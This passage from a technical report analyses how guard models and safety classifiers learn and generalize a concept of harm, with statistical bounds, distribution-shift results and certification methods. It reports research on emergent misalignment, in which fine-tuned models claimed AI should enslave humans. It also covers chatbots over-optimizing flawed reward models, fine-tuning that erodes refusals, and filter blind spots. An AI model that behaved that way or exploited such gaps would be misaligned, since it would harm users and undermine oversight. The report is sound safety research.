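The researchers then built a classifier, Latent Guard, from the score s averaged over all the model's layers. They needed only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples to compute the centers. On harmless XSTest prompts that the chat models had refused, it was 79 to 100 percent accurate. On harmful requests that the models had answered, its accuracy was 94 percent for Llama 2 but 59 percent for Llama 3 and 55 percent for Qwen2. Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained to recognize unsafe text, scored 46, 37 and 59 percent on those three sets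 of requests.

Latent Guard therefore relied less on phrasing than the probes did, and it learned from even fewer labels. It reads a different position from many earlier probes, averages over layers and compares centers instead of fitting a boundary, so we can't tell from these results which choice made the difference. It missed nearly half of the harmful requests that Qwen2 answered. Either Qwen2's own concept of harm doesn't cover those requests or the centers capture that concept poorly.

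The model may not have a single concept of harm. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varies with the type of risk, while refusal directions are more alike. Later training can also change the model's behavior without changing the concept. When the researchers fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests, the models began to comply with new ones too, but the requests' harmfulness scores hardly changed.

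### Removing whole topics from training

One way to test whether a guard model has a general concept of harm is to remove a whole type of harm from its training data. Islam and Surdeanu chose four risk topics in WildGuardMix at random, deleted every training example on them and trained LEG on the rest. They compared it with a version trained on all the topics.

| Topic | F1, topic in training | F1, topic removed |
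|---|---|---|
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |
| Disinformation | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |

LEG barely needed examples of violence to classify violent prompts as unsafe. None of its training prompts had that topic label, but its pretraining had exposed it to the vocabulary of violence, and prompts about hate speech or cyberattacks may have taught it what requests for help with wrongdoing look like. In the copyright category, by contrast, a request for the full text of a novel contains no threatening language and resembles many harmless requests for text.

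The drop for copyright is larger than it looks, because F1 also depends on the share of alarms that are correct. If each topic's test contained only harmful prompts, every alarm would be correct, and an F1 of 62.2 would mean that LEG caught about 45 percent of the copyright requests (0.622/(2 − 0.622)), compared with about 77 percent for the version trained on all topics. A filter that misses more than half of a category provides little protection against it, though Islam and Surdeanu call 62.2 "still reasonable" for an unseen topic.

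Four topics are too few to show how often a guard model fails this way, but the results suggest that labels on other topics help when the missing harm is similar to those topics. A developer who doesn't know which harm is missing can't easily judge that similarity.

The largest version of LEG did worse on WildGuardMix when it had trained on a different dataset. Its F1 was 87.7 after training on WildGuardMix itself, 79.0 after training on AEGIS2.0 and 67.5 after training on ToxicChat, which consists of real users' prompts. These drops are much smaller than those of the probes. They also overstate LEG's failure to generalize, because the datasets define harm differently and some of the "errors" only reflect differences in the annotators' instructions.

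When the researchers hid the word that LEG rated most unsafe in each AEGIS2.0 prompt, its F1 fell from 87.8 to 66.1, and hiding three words lowered it to 37.8. On WildGuardMix, hiding three words lowered F1 only from 88.0 to 77.7. The researchers take this as evidence that LEG relies on the words it highlights. The results don't show whether LEG uses those words superficially, because hiding "bomb" in "how to make a bomb" removes the harm as well as the alarming word.

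### Categories with few examples

Most training sets contain only a few examples of some types of harm, rather than omitting them completely. Kumar and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to sort their training prompts, and the prompts from three safety benchmarks, into categories of harm. The categories that each made up less than 5 percent of the training prompts added up to 14 percent of those prompts, but 39 percent of the benchmark prompts.

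The next table gives the share of benchmark prompts that received a harmful response, pooled across the three models. "Standard" means training in random order. "Staged" is the researchers' method, which divides the training pairs into three stages of increasing difficulty and draws on a growing pool of pairs within each stage. Between stages, it updates the reference model that the model in training is compared with.

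| Category | Share of training prompts | Harmful responses, standard | Harmful responses, staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 21.6% | 2.6% |
| Physical harm | 12.2% | 8.3% | 1.9% |
| Other or not clearly harmful | 10.6% | 51.8% | 32.1% |
| Economic harm | 3.4% | 32.6% | 8.2% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 24.2% | 3.8% |
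| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| All categories under 5% | 14.0% | 29.7% | 7.5% |
| All categories of 5% or more | 86.3% | 16.5% | 4.4% |

With standard training, the models gave harmful responses almost twice as often in the rare categories as in the common ones. The categories also differ in difficulty, so a shortage of examples may not fully explain the gap. Harmful requests for professional advice may be hard to recognize no matter how many examples a model has seen. The models gave no harmful responses in the child sexual abuse category, even though it had the fewest examples.

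Across all twelve categories in the study, the rank correlation between a category's share of training and its rate of harmful responses is only about −0.2. Without child sexual abuse and the catch-all "other" category, it is about −0.8, which would be a strong relationship. Excluding them is defensible because "other" isn't a type of harm and models may learn about child sexual abuse from pretraining, but the decision would be made after seeing that they weaken the correlation. Comparing these rates with each category's rate before safety training would help separate the effect of a category's difficulty from that of its share of training. Kumar and colleagues give the earlier rate only for whole benchmarks, where it was between 73 and 94 percent.

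The staged method cut harmful responses in the rare categories from 29.7 to 7.5 percent without adding any examples to them. For malware, the rate fell from 24.2 to 3.8 percent. The models refused at most about 1 percent of the harmless XSTest prompts, so the improvement wasn't due to refusing more of everything. The standard models' failures in rare categories therefore came partly from how training used the labels, and not only from how few labels there were.

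All of these rates are based on labels from GPT-4o-mini, which also filtered the training pairs. Its labels matched human judgments on 93 percent of 200 responses, and most of its errors were harmful responses labeled safe. The models were therefore trained and tested on roughly the same concept of harm.

### Harms outside the listed categories

Guard models often have a fixed list of categories, and a new kind of harm may not fit any of them. *RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants to live secretly in an abandoned ski lodge to avoid paying rent. Annotators of one safety dataset labeled this request as criminal planning, but Google's guard model ShieldGemma didn't flag it. Google had trained the model on four categories (dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit information), and none of them covers trespassing.

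ShieldGemma was right to let the request through if the labels were meant to define the four categories. If they were meant as evidence of harm in general, this was an error, and the examples didn't convey enough about harm.

Zheng and colleagues compared several guard models on the test set of WildGuardMix, which has its own categories and which none of the models had trained on. On the test set's ordinary prompts, ShieldGemma had an F1 of 0.60 and Llama Guard 0.87. Their own model, RSafe, writes out its reasoning about a list of categories before it gives a verdict. Its F1 was 0.85 with its usual list and 0.90 with the test set's categories.

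Reasoning alone therefore didn't put RSafe ahead of Llama Guard. RSafe gained from being told which harms to look for, and the researchers acknowledge that a user can only name harms that someone has already thought of. The comparison between ShieldGemma and the others is also hard to interpret, because the models differ in much more than their categories.

In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried to train a guard model to detect risks that its list of categories doesn't cover. They labeled about 87,000 texts, images and combinations of the two as safe or unsafe and assigned the unsafe ones to categories. During training, they randomly deleted categories from the list given to the model. If the right category was missing, they rewarded the model for reporting that nothing on the list fit, and rewarded it further for proposing a name close in meaning to the missing one. They report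 that ProGuard improved detection of risks outside the list by 52.6 percent and description of those risks by 64.8 percent.

Deleting a category from the list gives the model a much easier test than deleting the category's examples, which is what Islam and Surdeanu did. ProGuard still trained on cases from the deleted category, labeled "unsafe". It learned to notice when a list of harms is missing a category, which is useful, but recognizing a harm that no annotator has ever marked unsafe would be a different test.

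Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions on a computer, can cause harm through a series of actions that are each harmless alone. Suppose an office agent opens the payroll file, copies it to a project folder and then makes the folder public. Annotators who saw each action separately could correctly label it harmless, since employees do all three every day. Done in this order, the actions publish everyone's salary. A guard model trained on labels for single actions would have no examples of this kind of harm. Labeling whole sequences would provide some examples, but there are far more sequences than single actions, and switching two steps can change the correct label.

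### Narrow examples that teach a broad concept

Besides learning something narrower than harm, a model can generalize too broadly from its training examples. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a coding request with insecure code and doesn't mention the flaw. When they asked the new model selected questions on subjects other than code, about 20 percent of its answers were misaligned. Some claimed that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

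The examples fit at least two concepts of how to respond: "write insecure code when asked for code" and "act against the user's interests". Training moved the model partly toward the second. The vulnerable code alone didn't cause this. In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the model trained on them didn't become broadly misaligned. The changed request made the same code helpful, so the examples no longer fit the second concept.

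In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues proposed an explanation for why a model would learn the broad concept when the narrow one also fits. They fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, and to get one that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to penalize changes in its behavior on other subjects. Without the penalty, training favored the broad solution, which fit the examples better for the same amount of change to the model's parameters. Its performance also degraded less when the researchers slightly disturbed those parameters.

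On this explanation, a general tendency to be harmful is simpler than "bad medical advice" when expressed in the features a model has from pretraining, even if it sounds less simple to us. The SVM's classification of the mugger changed for a similar reason when someone redescribed the four acts. The explanation is plausible, but measuring which solution is easier doesn't fully explain why pretraining made it easier.

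The broad concept also appears unevenly in models' answers. In the original experiments, most answers from the GPT-4o model were still normal, and an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, showed the effect less often. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to continue lists of numbers with numbers that have sinister associations, such as 666. That model gave misaligned answers to other questions only if their format resembled that of the training examples, so a tester who asked the same questions in ordinary prose would have missed the problem.

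## Statistical guarantees and the distribution they depend on

No one can test a guard model on every possible request, but a tester can put an upper bound on its error rate by testing it on a random sample. She doesn't need to know which concept the model has learned. The bound applies only to requests drawn from the same distribution as her sample.

### No errors in n cases

Suppose a guard model misclassifies a share p of requests. It classifies one random request correctly with probability 1 − p, and n independent ones with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a perfect score becomes. A model has a 5 percent chance of a perfect score when

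p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

where the 3 is approximately ln 20. If the model makes no errors on n requests, the tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that its error rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests systems trained by reinforcement learning, uses the same formula with other numbers: 45 runs without a failure put the failure rate below 5 percent with 90 percent confidence.

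For n = 3,000, the limit is 0.1 percent. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) points out that the expected number of failures is the failure rate times the number of requests. A service with a million requests a day could therefore fail 1,000 times a day after a perfect score on 3,000 cases.

Public safety tests are usually small. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reviews eight of them, the largest with 2,100 prompts. A model that gives harmful responses to 0.1 percent of prompts would have a 73 percent chance of a perfect score on the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT and a 59 percent chance on the 520 prompts of AdvBench. A perfect score on 520 prompts shows only, with 95 percent confidence, that the rate of harmful responses is below 0.57 percent for prompts like those in the test.

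The 95 percent describes the method, not the particular model. If 100 developers each tested a model with a 0.1 percent error rate on their own set of 3,000 cases, about five would see no errors. The chance that a model with a perfect score is below the limit also depends on how good such models usually are, so it need not be 95 percent.

The method also works when the model makes some errors. The guard model that matched the labels on 970 of 1,000 requests had an observed error rate of 3 percent, and the 95 percent upper limit is about 4 percent.

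### PAC learning

The rule of three describes a finished system. Learning theory also asks when training on labels will produce a good one. The best-known answer is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner receives n labeled cases drawn from a distribution P and returns a concept h. Let err_P(h) be the probability that h misclassifies a new case from P. A PAC guarantee has the form

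Pr[err_P(h) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

It must hold for every distribution P and every true concept c* in the hypothesis class, provided that n is large enough.

"Probably" means that the learner may fail with probability δ, because the labeled cases may happen to be unrepresentative. "Approximately" means that even a successful learner may misclassify a share ε of new cases, and the guarantee doesn't specify which ones. If 0.1 percent of requests are about poisons, a guard model with an error rate of 0.1 percent could get every one of them wrong. A system that answers only in the region of agreement needs no such allowance for error, but it may have to abstain often.

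For a finite hypothesis class H, we can work out how many labels are enough. A concept with an error rate above ε fits n random labels with probability less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |H| such concepts, so the probability that any of them fits all the labels is at most |H|e^(−εn). This is no more than δ if

n ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε.

With a single concept and δ = 0.05, this is the rule of three again. The extra term ln|H| is needed because the learner uses the same labels to choose a concept and to check it. To reach an error rate of 0.1 percent, a learner with the 20 monotone concepts needs about 6,000 labels, and one with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ concepts needs about 696,000. A network with 8 billion parameters of 16 bits each can represent so many concepts that it would need about 90 trillion labels by this formula. Sharper bounds exist, but a developer of a large model will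 usually get a far better guarantee by ignoring how it was trained and testing it on fresh cases.

### Random draws, a fixed system and correct labels

The calculation for fresh cases is valid only if the cases are independent random draws, nobody has used them to build or choose the system, and their labels are correct.

Variants of the same test case are not independent. Suppose a tester writes 300 templates and makes ten variants of each. If a model that fails on one variant usually fails on all ten, her 3,000 cases provide little more information than 300 independent ones, and a perfect score only puts the error rate below about 1 percent.

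Published results often lack a usable n. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) audited AI developers' reports of zero or near-zero failure rates. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, and an Anthropic result counted tasks on which the model had 30 attempts each. Neither count can go directly into the formula as a number of independent cases. A "0%" reported without a denominator may also be a small failure rate rounded down.

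The second condition fails when engineers fix the errors a test reveals and then run the same test again. The model will probably get a perfect score, but the engineers have now fitted it to those cases. Choosing among models causes a similar problem. If a developer has 20 models, each with an error rate of 0.1 percent, and tests each on a separate set of 3,000 cases, the probability that at least one gets a perfect score is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. She can't then report that model's score as if it were the only one she had tested.

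Testers may also want to watch the results and stop early, which the simple formula doesn't allow. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a method for a related problem. It maintains an upper bound on the probability that the next random case will reveal a failure not yet seen. With high probability, the bound is valid throughout the test, so the tester can stop as soon as it is low enough. Any useful bound of this kind must depend on the results, because a system's failures might be spread over so many rare cases that even a long test would miss nearly all of them.

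If the labels are sometimes wrong, the test measures how often the model disagrees with the labels, not how often it is wrong about harm. A model's verdict h(x) can differ from the correct label c*(x) only if it differs from the recorded label y or if y itself is wrong. Therefore

Pr[h(x) ≠ c*(x)] ≤ Pr[h(x) ≠ y] + Pr[y ≠ c*(x)].

If annotators mislabel a share e of cases, the limit on the true error rate after a perfect score on n cases rises from 3/n to 3/n + e. With e = 2 percent and n = 3,000, the limit is 2.1 percent. Testing 30,000 cases would lower it only to 2.01 percent.

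A model can come close to this worst case if it trains on labels from the same annotators and learns their mistakes, because the test then counts every shared mistake as correct. For example, a model with a perfect score on Kumar and colleagues' automatic labels, which matched human judgments 93 percent of the time, could still have a true error rate of about 7 percent if the humans were right. Where people disagree because they have no settled view, e has no definite value, and the test measures only how well the model agrees with the panel.

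The measured failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, the model Gemma failed to refuse 14 percent of the time but produced almost no gibberish, while GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6 percent of the time. An operator who counts only harmful responses will get a different failure rate from one who counts every response that isn't a clear refusal.

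### When the distribution changes

A guarantee for requests from P says little about requests from a different distribution Q unless the two are close. The usual measure of closeness is the total variation distance, TV(P, Q), which is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any set of cases. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no cases in common. For any model h,

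err_Q(h) ≤ err_P(h) + TV(P, Q).

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves a version of this for abstentions, and the same argument works for errors. We can draw a case from Q by drawing one from P and then, with probability TV(P, Q), replacing it with another. At worst, the model misclassifies every replacement.

For example, a company might test a guard model on requests that are 99.5 percent English and 0.5 percent Tagalog, and then launch its chatbot in the Philippines.

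| Requests | Error rate | Share in the test | Share after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0% | 99.5% | 89.5% |
| Tagalog | 20% | 0.5% | 10.5% |
| Overall error rate | | 0.1% | 2.1% |

The model hasn't changed, but it now makes 21 times as many errors, or 21,000 per million daily requests. If the mix of requests within each language stays the same, the total variation distance is 10 percentage points, so the inequality allows an error rate of up to 10.1 percent. The actual increase is smaller because it equals the change in the Tagalog share times the difference between the two error rates, 0.10 × 0.20, or 2 percentage points. If the model had misclassified every Tagalog request, the error rate would have risen by the full 10 points.

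If the company knows the new shares, it can correct for them. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) traces this method, importance weighting, to work by Shimodaira in 2000. Here each Tagalog case in the test would count 21 times, because Tagalog's new share of 10.5 percent is 21 times its old share of 0.5 percent. But only about 15 of 3,000 test cases would be in Tagalog, and even with a perfect score on those 15, the true error rate could still be as high as about 18 percent. If the test contains no Tagalog at all, the method can't correct for it.

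The company could also try to use unlabeled requests to measure the shift. The total variation distance is hard to estimate for text because almost every request is new, so researchers have proposed distances that count only differences relevant to the hypothesis class. According to *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026), unlabeled data are enough to estimate such distances, but computing them can take exponential time even for linear classifiers. The resulting bounds also include the lowest combined error that any one concept in the class achieves on both distributions. The company can't determine this error from unlabeled requests, so it has to assume that the error is small.

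### When a system optimizes the score

Developers often use labels to train a reward model, which scores a chatbot's responses, and then train the chatbot to get high scores. This changes the chatbot's responses, so the training itself produces an unfavorable distribution shift. The reward model learns mostly from common responses, and its mistakes on rare ones add little to its average error. But training the chatbot to get high scores favors any response that the reward model scores too highly, even if that response was rare before.

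Suppose 1 in 1,000 of a chatbot's responses to some request is harmful but gets the highest possible score, while the reward model gives every other response a correct, lower score. The reward model is then 99.9 percent accurate on randomly chosen responses. If the developer has the chatbot write 100 responses and send the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N, the chance that the user gets a harmful response is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10 percent. With 1,000 responses the chance is about 63 percent, although the reward model's accuracy on randomly chosen responses is still 99.9 percent.

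*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term "generalization gap" for the difference between a reward model's accuracy on its training responses and its accuracy on the optimized chatbot's responses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) concludes that high accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't guarantee good behavior after optimization. Experiments by Gao and colleagues, described in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), support this. They optimized chatbots against a learned reward model and scored the results with a separate reference model. The two scores diverged under both best-of-N and reinforcement learning, for reward models of every size they tried.

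Optimizing a learned score can fail even if the score fits every label perfectly. Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, give an abstract example that we can describe in terms of harm. Each request has two possible responses, a refusal and a detailed answer. Refusals are always acceptable. The detailed answers are all harmful, but the scorer has to learn this from labels. It can rate the detailed answer correctly for every labeled request and still rate it as acceptable for every other request. Both responses to a new request then get the same score, so a system that breaks ties in favor of detail will always give a harmful answer, while a system that always refused would avoid this without needing any labels.

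In this example, the hypothesis class is so large that labels for old requests give no information about new ones. A second example makes the problem harder to avoid. The possible responses to each request run from mild to explicit, and the cutoff for acceptability is unknown and varies between requests. The chatbot offers the two responses on either side of the cutoff. Any pass-or-fail scorer chosen in advance will be wrong about roughly half of such responses, on average over the possible cutoffs. But if at least one of the two is acceptable, the milder one must be, so a system that compares them can always choose correctly. A numerical scorer could also succeed here by giving milder responses higher scores.

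Hanneke and colleagues turn this idea into a general method. The system learns to compare two responses, then holds a tournament among k candidates and picks the one with the most wins. They prove exactly which classes of scoring rules allow this kind of learning. The proof assumes that new requests come from the same distribution as the labeled ones, and that the original chatbot has at least some fixed chance of producing an acceptable response. The number of labeled requests needed grows roughly with k², because an error in any of the k(k − 1)/2 comparisons could lead to a bad choice.

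Some ways of optimizing are less dangerous than best-of-N. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) studied policy gradient, the standard method for training chatbots with rewards. This method adjusts the probability of each response in proportion to how likely the chatbot already is to produce it, so a scoring error hardly affects the result if the wrongly scored response is improbable enough at the start.

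One theorem shows that a flaw in the reward model needn't dominate training if it is improbable enough at the start. The permitted initial probability depends on the length of training, T, and is proportional to e^(−10B²T), where B measures the size of the features that describe responses. With B = 1, training for two units of time instead of one makes the permitted probability about 22,000 times smaller. The theorem covers only a simplified chatbot with a single prompt, and it gives no fixed level of rarity below which a developer can ignore flaws.

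### Abstaining on unfamiliar cases

People can also search for errors. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of spammers who alter explicit images until a filter no longer recognizes them. A spammer who finds one image that gets through can send it a million times, and the filter's error rate on those messages will be 100 percent. A classifier that always answers can have a guarantee against this only if it makes no mistakes.

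Goldwasser and colleagues obtained a guarantee for arbitrary test cases by letting the classifier abstain and by giving it the test cases, without labels, before it decides where to abstain. Let rej_P be the share of cases from the old distribution P on which it abstains, and let err_Q be the share of cases from the new distribution Q that it answers wrongly. They require that

Pr[rej_P + err_Q ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

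for every pair of distributions P and Q, even if they have nothing in common.

The Rejectron algorithm starts by training an ordinary classifier h on the labels. It then looks for a rival concept that agrees with h on the labeled cases but disagrees with it on many of the new ones, and abstains wherever the two disagree. It repeats this until no rival disagrees with h on more than a small share of the new cases the algorithm still classifies.

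With the lock-and-alarm labels, suppose h is c₁, which covers getting past any lock or alarm, and the rival is c₂, which covers entering without the owner's consent. The two disagree about requests from people locked out of their own homes. Rejectron can ignore the disagreement if few of the new requests are of this kind, but it abstains on them if there are many.

The guarantee holds because the true concept c* fits every label, so it is always one of the possible rivals to h. If h were wrong about many of the new cases it still answered, c* would disagree with h on those cases, and Rejectron wouldn't have stopped. Rejectron also never abstains on a labeled case, so it seldom abstains on new cases from P.

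How many cases it needs depends on the VC dimension d of the hypothesis class, which is the largest number of cases that its concepts can label in every possible way. For the 20 monotone concepts, d is 3: the falling brick, the boxer's punch and the diary can receive any combination of labels, but no set of four acts can. With n labeled and n unlabeled cases, err_Q is at most 2ε* and rej_P at most ε*, with probability 1 − δ, where

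ε* = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

For d = 10, n = 100,000 and 95 percent confidence, this guarantee allows errors on up to 20 percent of the new cases and abstentions on up to 10 percent of the old ones. With 10 million cases of each kind, the limits fall to about 2.3 and 1.2 percent. They shrink roughly as 1/√n, compared with roughly 1/n in ordinary learning. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this slower rate in general.

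The guarantee also doesn't limit how often the classifier abstains on the new cases. Its abstention rate can exceed rej_P by up to the total variation distance, so in an entirely unfamiliar setting it may abstain on every case. Abstaining is still better than answering wrongly, and the operator learns from it that the labels don't cover the new requests, but someone then has to decide what to do with them.

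Label errors matter more here than in an ordinary test. If even the best concept in the class disagrees with a share η of the labels, no algorithm can guarantee that both err_Q and rej_P are below √(η/8), which is 5 percent when η is 2 percent. The guarantee also assumes that the correct label for a case stays the same. If a new law or policy changes what counts as harmful, the algorithm won't detect the change from the unlabeled requests.

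A guard model has to answer at once, but Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that a filter can also run the algorithm afterward, for example by reviewing each day's traffic and flagging doubtful items. They tested a simplified version on handwriting, training classifiers on eight lowercase letters and then adding either capitals or thousands of near copies of letters that a classifier had misread. A second classifier, trained to tell the old letters from the new mixture, decided where to abstain. With a suitable threshold, it kept errors low in both cases and accepted most of the ordinary letters. SelectiveNet, an existing method that chooses where to abstain without seeing the new data, worked on the capitals but not on the near copies.

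The main practical obstacle is computing time. Rejectron has to find the best-fitting concept in its class at every step, which is infeasible for many simple classes. In 2026, Klivans and colleagues compared learners that can abstain on single cases with learners that can only accept or reject a whole set of new cases. They proved that, without assumptions about the distributions, the two tasks are equally hard to compute. Both are probably intractable for linear classifiers, but an efficient method exists if, before seeing the new cases, the learner can request labels for cases it chooses.

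Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, instead assume that the training distribution has a convenient form. One of their results covers concepts made of alternatives, such as "injury likely and no consent, or deception and financial loss". For s alternatives and m yes-or-no features, their method's running time is about m raised to a power of order (log s)², whereas the best earlier method needed a power of roughly √s. The result assumes nothing about the form of the new distribution, but it does assume that every combination of features is equally common in the training data, which isn't true of real requests.

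*Learning When to Stop* extends the approach to systems that learn to act by imitation, which can stop when conditions are unfamiliar.

### Sampling requirements instead of cases

A rare kind of harm barely affects an average error rate, so a model can have an excellent average score and still fail badly on that harm. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, October 2026) proposes a framework called Aligned-PAC, in which a tester randomly draws whole requirements as well as cases.

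Each requirement, which they call a proxy, has three parts: a loss function that scores behavior, a distribution of cases, and a threshold for acceptable loss. For a chatbot, one requirement might be that no more than 1 percent of answers to questions about children's medicines recommend a dangerous dose. Their own example is a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. The car can raise its average score by driving better on wide, empty roads while getting worse at avoiding rare hazards. If avoiding hazards is a separate requirement with its own cases, good driving on empty roads can't make up for failing it.

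The requirements come from a population 𝒯, a distribution over all the requirements that represent what the designers want. For a requirement t, let r_t be the system's average loss and τ_t the threshold. Its violation is r_t − τ_t if that is positive, and 0 otherwise. The system's risk on a set of requirements is the average squared violation. The misalignment gap is its risk on the whole population minus its risk on the requirements used in training:

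G = R(𝒯) − R(training requirements).

A large gap means the system has learned to meet the requirements it trained on but not others like them. A small gap isn't enough by itself, because the system could violate both kinds equally.

Theorem 1 gives a way to estimate the gap for a finished system. The tester draws N new requirements from the population and tests k fresh cases for each, then does the same with N random draws from the training requirements. To estimate G to within ε with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to take

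N = 8 ln(4/δ)/ε² and k = 1/ε,

both rounded up. For ε = 0.1 and 95 percent confidence, N is 3,506 and k is 10, so the test uses 3,506 fresh requirements and 2 × 3,506 × 10 = 70,120 fresh cases.

An accuracy of 0.1 still allows large violations, because the misalignment gap squares them. Suppose a system meets all its training requirements but exceeds the threshold of every other requirement by 0.3, for example by giving harmful answers 31 percent of the time when the limit is 1 percent. Its misalignment gap is only 0.09, and the test might estimate it as zero. For an accuracy of 0.01, the formula gives about 350,000 new requirements and 70 million cases. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua have a better estimator, for which the number of cases grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³. They prove that no method can improve on that rate in general.

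The pass-or-fail test requires less testing and is easier to interpret. The tester draws new requirements, tests each on a batch of cases and accepts the system only if it passes them all. If the system passes 60 requirements with 35 cases each, or 2,100 cases, the tester can conclude with 95 percent confidence that it exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on at most 10 percent of requirements. The calculation resembles the rule of three, but if ε is that maximum share of requirements, it needs about 6/ε requirements instead of 3/ε because a batch of 35 cases is only guaranteed to have at least a 50 percent chance of catching a violation of that size.

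A margin of 0.1 is usually far too large for harm. Reducing it to 0.001 would take about 350,000 cases for each requirement. A good system can also fail the test by chance if its loss is close to a threshold.

These results depend on the same conditions as an ordinary test. The tester must draw the requirements and cases independently, and anyone who uses the results to modify the system must test it again on new requirements and cases. Each loss function must also measure harm correctly, so mistaken labels can distort the result for a requirement just as they distort an error rate. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many requirements a system must train on before it will meet new ones. They give a training method that, under strong assumptions, satisfies all the training requirements, but it has no guarantee for other requirements.

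The most serious difficulty, which Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge, is that someone has to supply a population of requirements that represents what people want. A company can draw random requests from its chatbot's logs, but there is no log of requirements. If the designers write thousands of near duplicates about violent language and none about an office agent that publishes a payroll file through a series of ordinary steps, the agent can pass every test and still publish the file. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could generate requirements and look for missing ones, but warn that it may have the same blind spots as the system under test.

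Aligned-PAC lets designers give a rare but serious harm as much weight as they think it deserves, which they couldn't do by sampling user requests at random. The weights then reflect the designers' judgment about which harms matter, and testing on new cases, however many, can't show whether that judgment is right.

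## Proofs about regions drawn around the examples

A random test can put an upper bound on how often a guard model errs on requests like those in the sample, but it can't rule out a few errors. A certificate is a proof that a classifier gives the required verdict at every point of a stated region, so it rules out all errors there, whatever the distribution of requests. Researchers have to choose the region, and for harm they have drawn it around labeled examples.

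### Three theorems

A developer who claims to have proved that a guard model recognizes harm could mean any of three theorems. As before, c* is the correct concept of harm, and h is the concept the model has learned.

The *list theorem* is that the model is right about every labeled case, so h(xᵢ) = yᵢ for i = 1, …, n. The developer can prove it without mathematics by running the model on all n cases and comparing its verdicts with the labels.

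The *region theorem* is that h(x) = 1 for every x in a region S that the developer built from the harmful examples. S usually contains infinitely many points, so nobody can check them one at a time.

The *harm theorem* is that h(x) = 1 for every x with c*(x) = 1. When people hear that someone has proved a filter safe, they usually hope that this is the theorem that was proved.

The harm theorem follows from the region theorem if S contains every harmful request, an assumption this report calls the covering premise. The region theorem guarantees that the model flags every request in S, so under the covering premise the model flags every harmful request. Without the premise, some harmful requests may lie outside S, where the region theorem does not apply.

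A single harmful example outside S refutes the covering premise, but the labels can't prove it. If S leaves out even one unlabeled case, some concept that fits all the labels counts that case as harmful. A random sample of harmful cases can also be used to bound how much harm lies outside S, but only for the distribution the sample came from.

A developer could make the premise true by letting S contain everything, but the region theorem would require the model to flag every request, including one for a bread recipe. To be useful, S has to contain all harm and little else.

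For the chatbot with four lock-and-alarm labels, S might be all requests for help getting past a lock or an alarm. A proof that the model flags everything in S would cover countless ways of asking for help getting past a neighbor's lock, but not a request for a nerve agent recipe, which is outside S. It would also guarantee that the model flags the request from the woman locked out of her own house, because she is asking for help getting past a lock.

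Assuming a hypothesis class doesn't necessarily supply the covering premise. Suppose a designer assumes that harm is a box, meaning that a case is harmful exactly when each of its measurements lies within a certain range. The true box contains all the harmful examples, so it contains the smallest box around them. The smallest box therefore contains only harm, but some harm will lie outside it unless the examples reach every side of the true box.

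### A ball around each example

Researchers first proved region theorems about neural networks mainly for images, and they usually drew a small region around each labeled example. A classifier is locally robust at xᵢ if it gives the label yᵢ to everything within a distance ε:

h(x) = yᵢ whenever ‖x − xᵢ‖ ≤ ε.

Mathematicians call the set of points within a distance ε of an example a ball, even when the distance measure makes it a cube. For images, the distance is often the largest change to any one pixel. If pixels run from 0 for black to 1 for white, a ball with ε = 0.1 contains every image in which no pixel differs from the example's by more than 0.1.

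The simplest way to prove local robustness is to track the lowest and highest values that each number inside the network can take while the input stays in the ball. If the lowest possible score for the right class is still above the highest possible score for any other class, the network classifies the whole ball correctly. These ranges get looser from layer to layer, so the method can fail to prove that a deep network is robust even when it is. Better tools split the problem into parts and find limits for each part separately.

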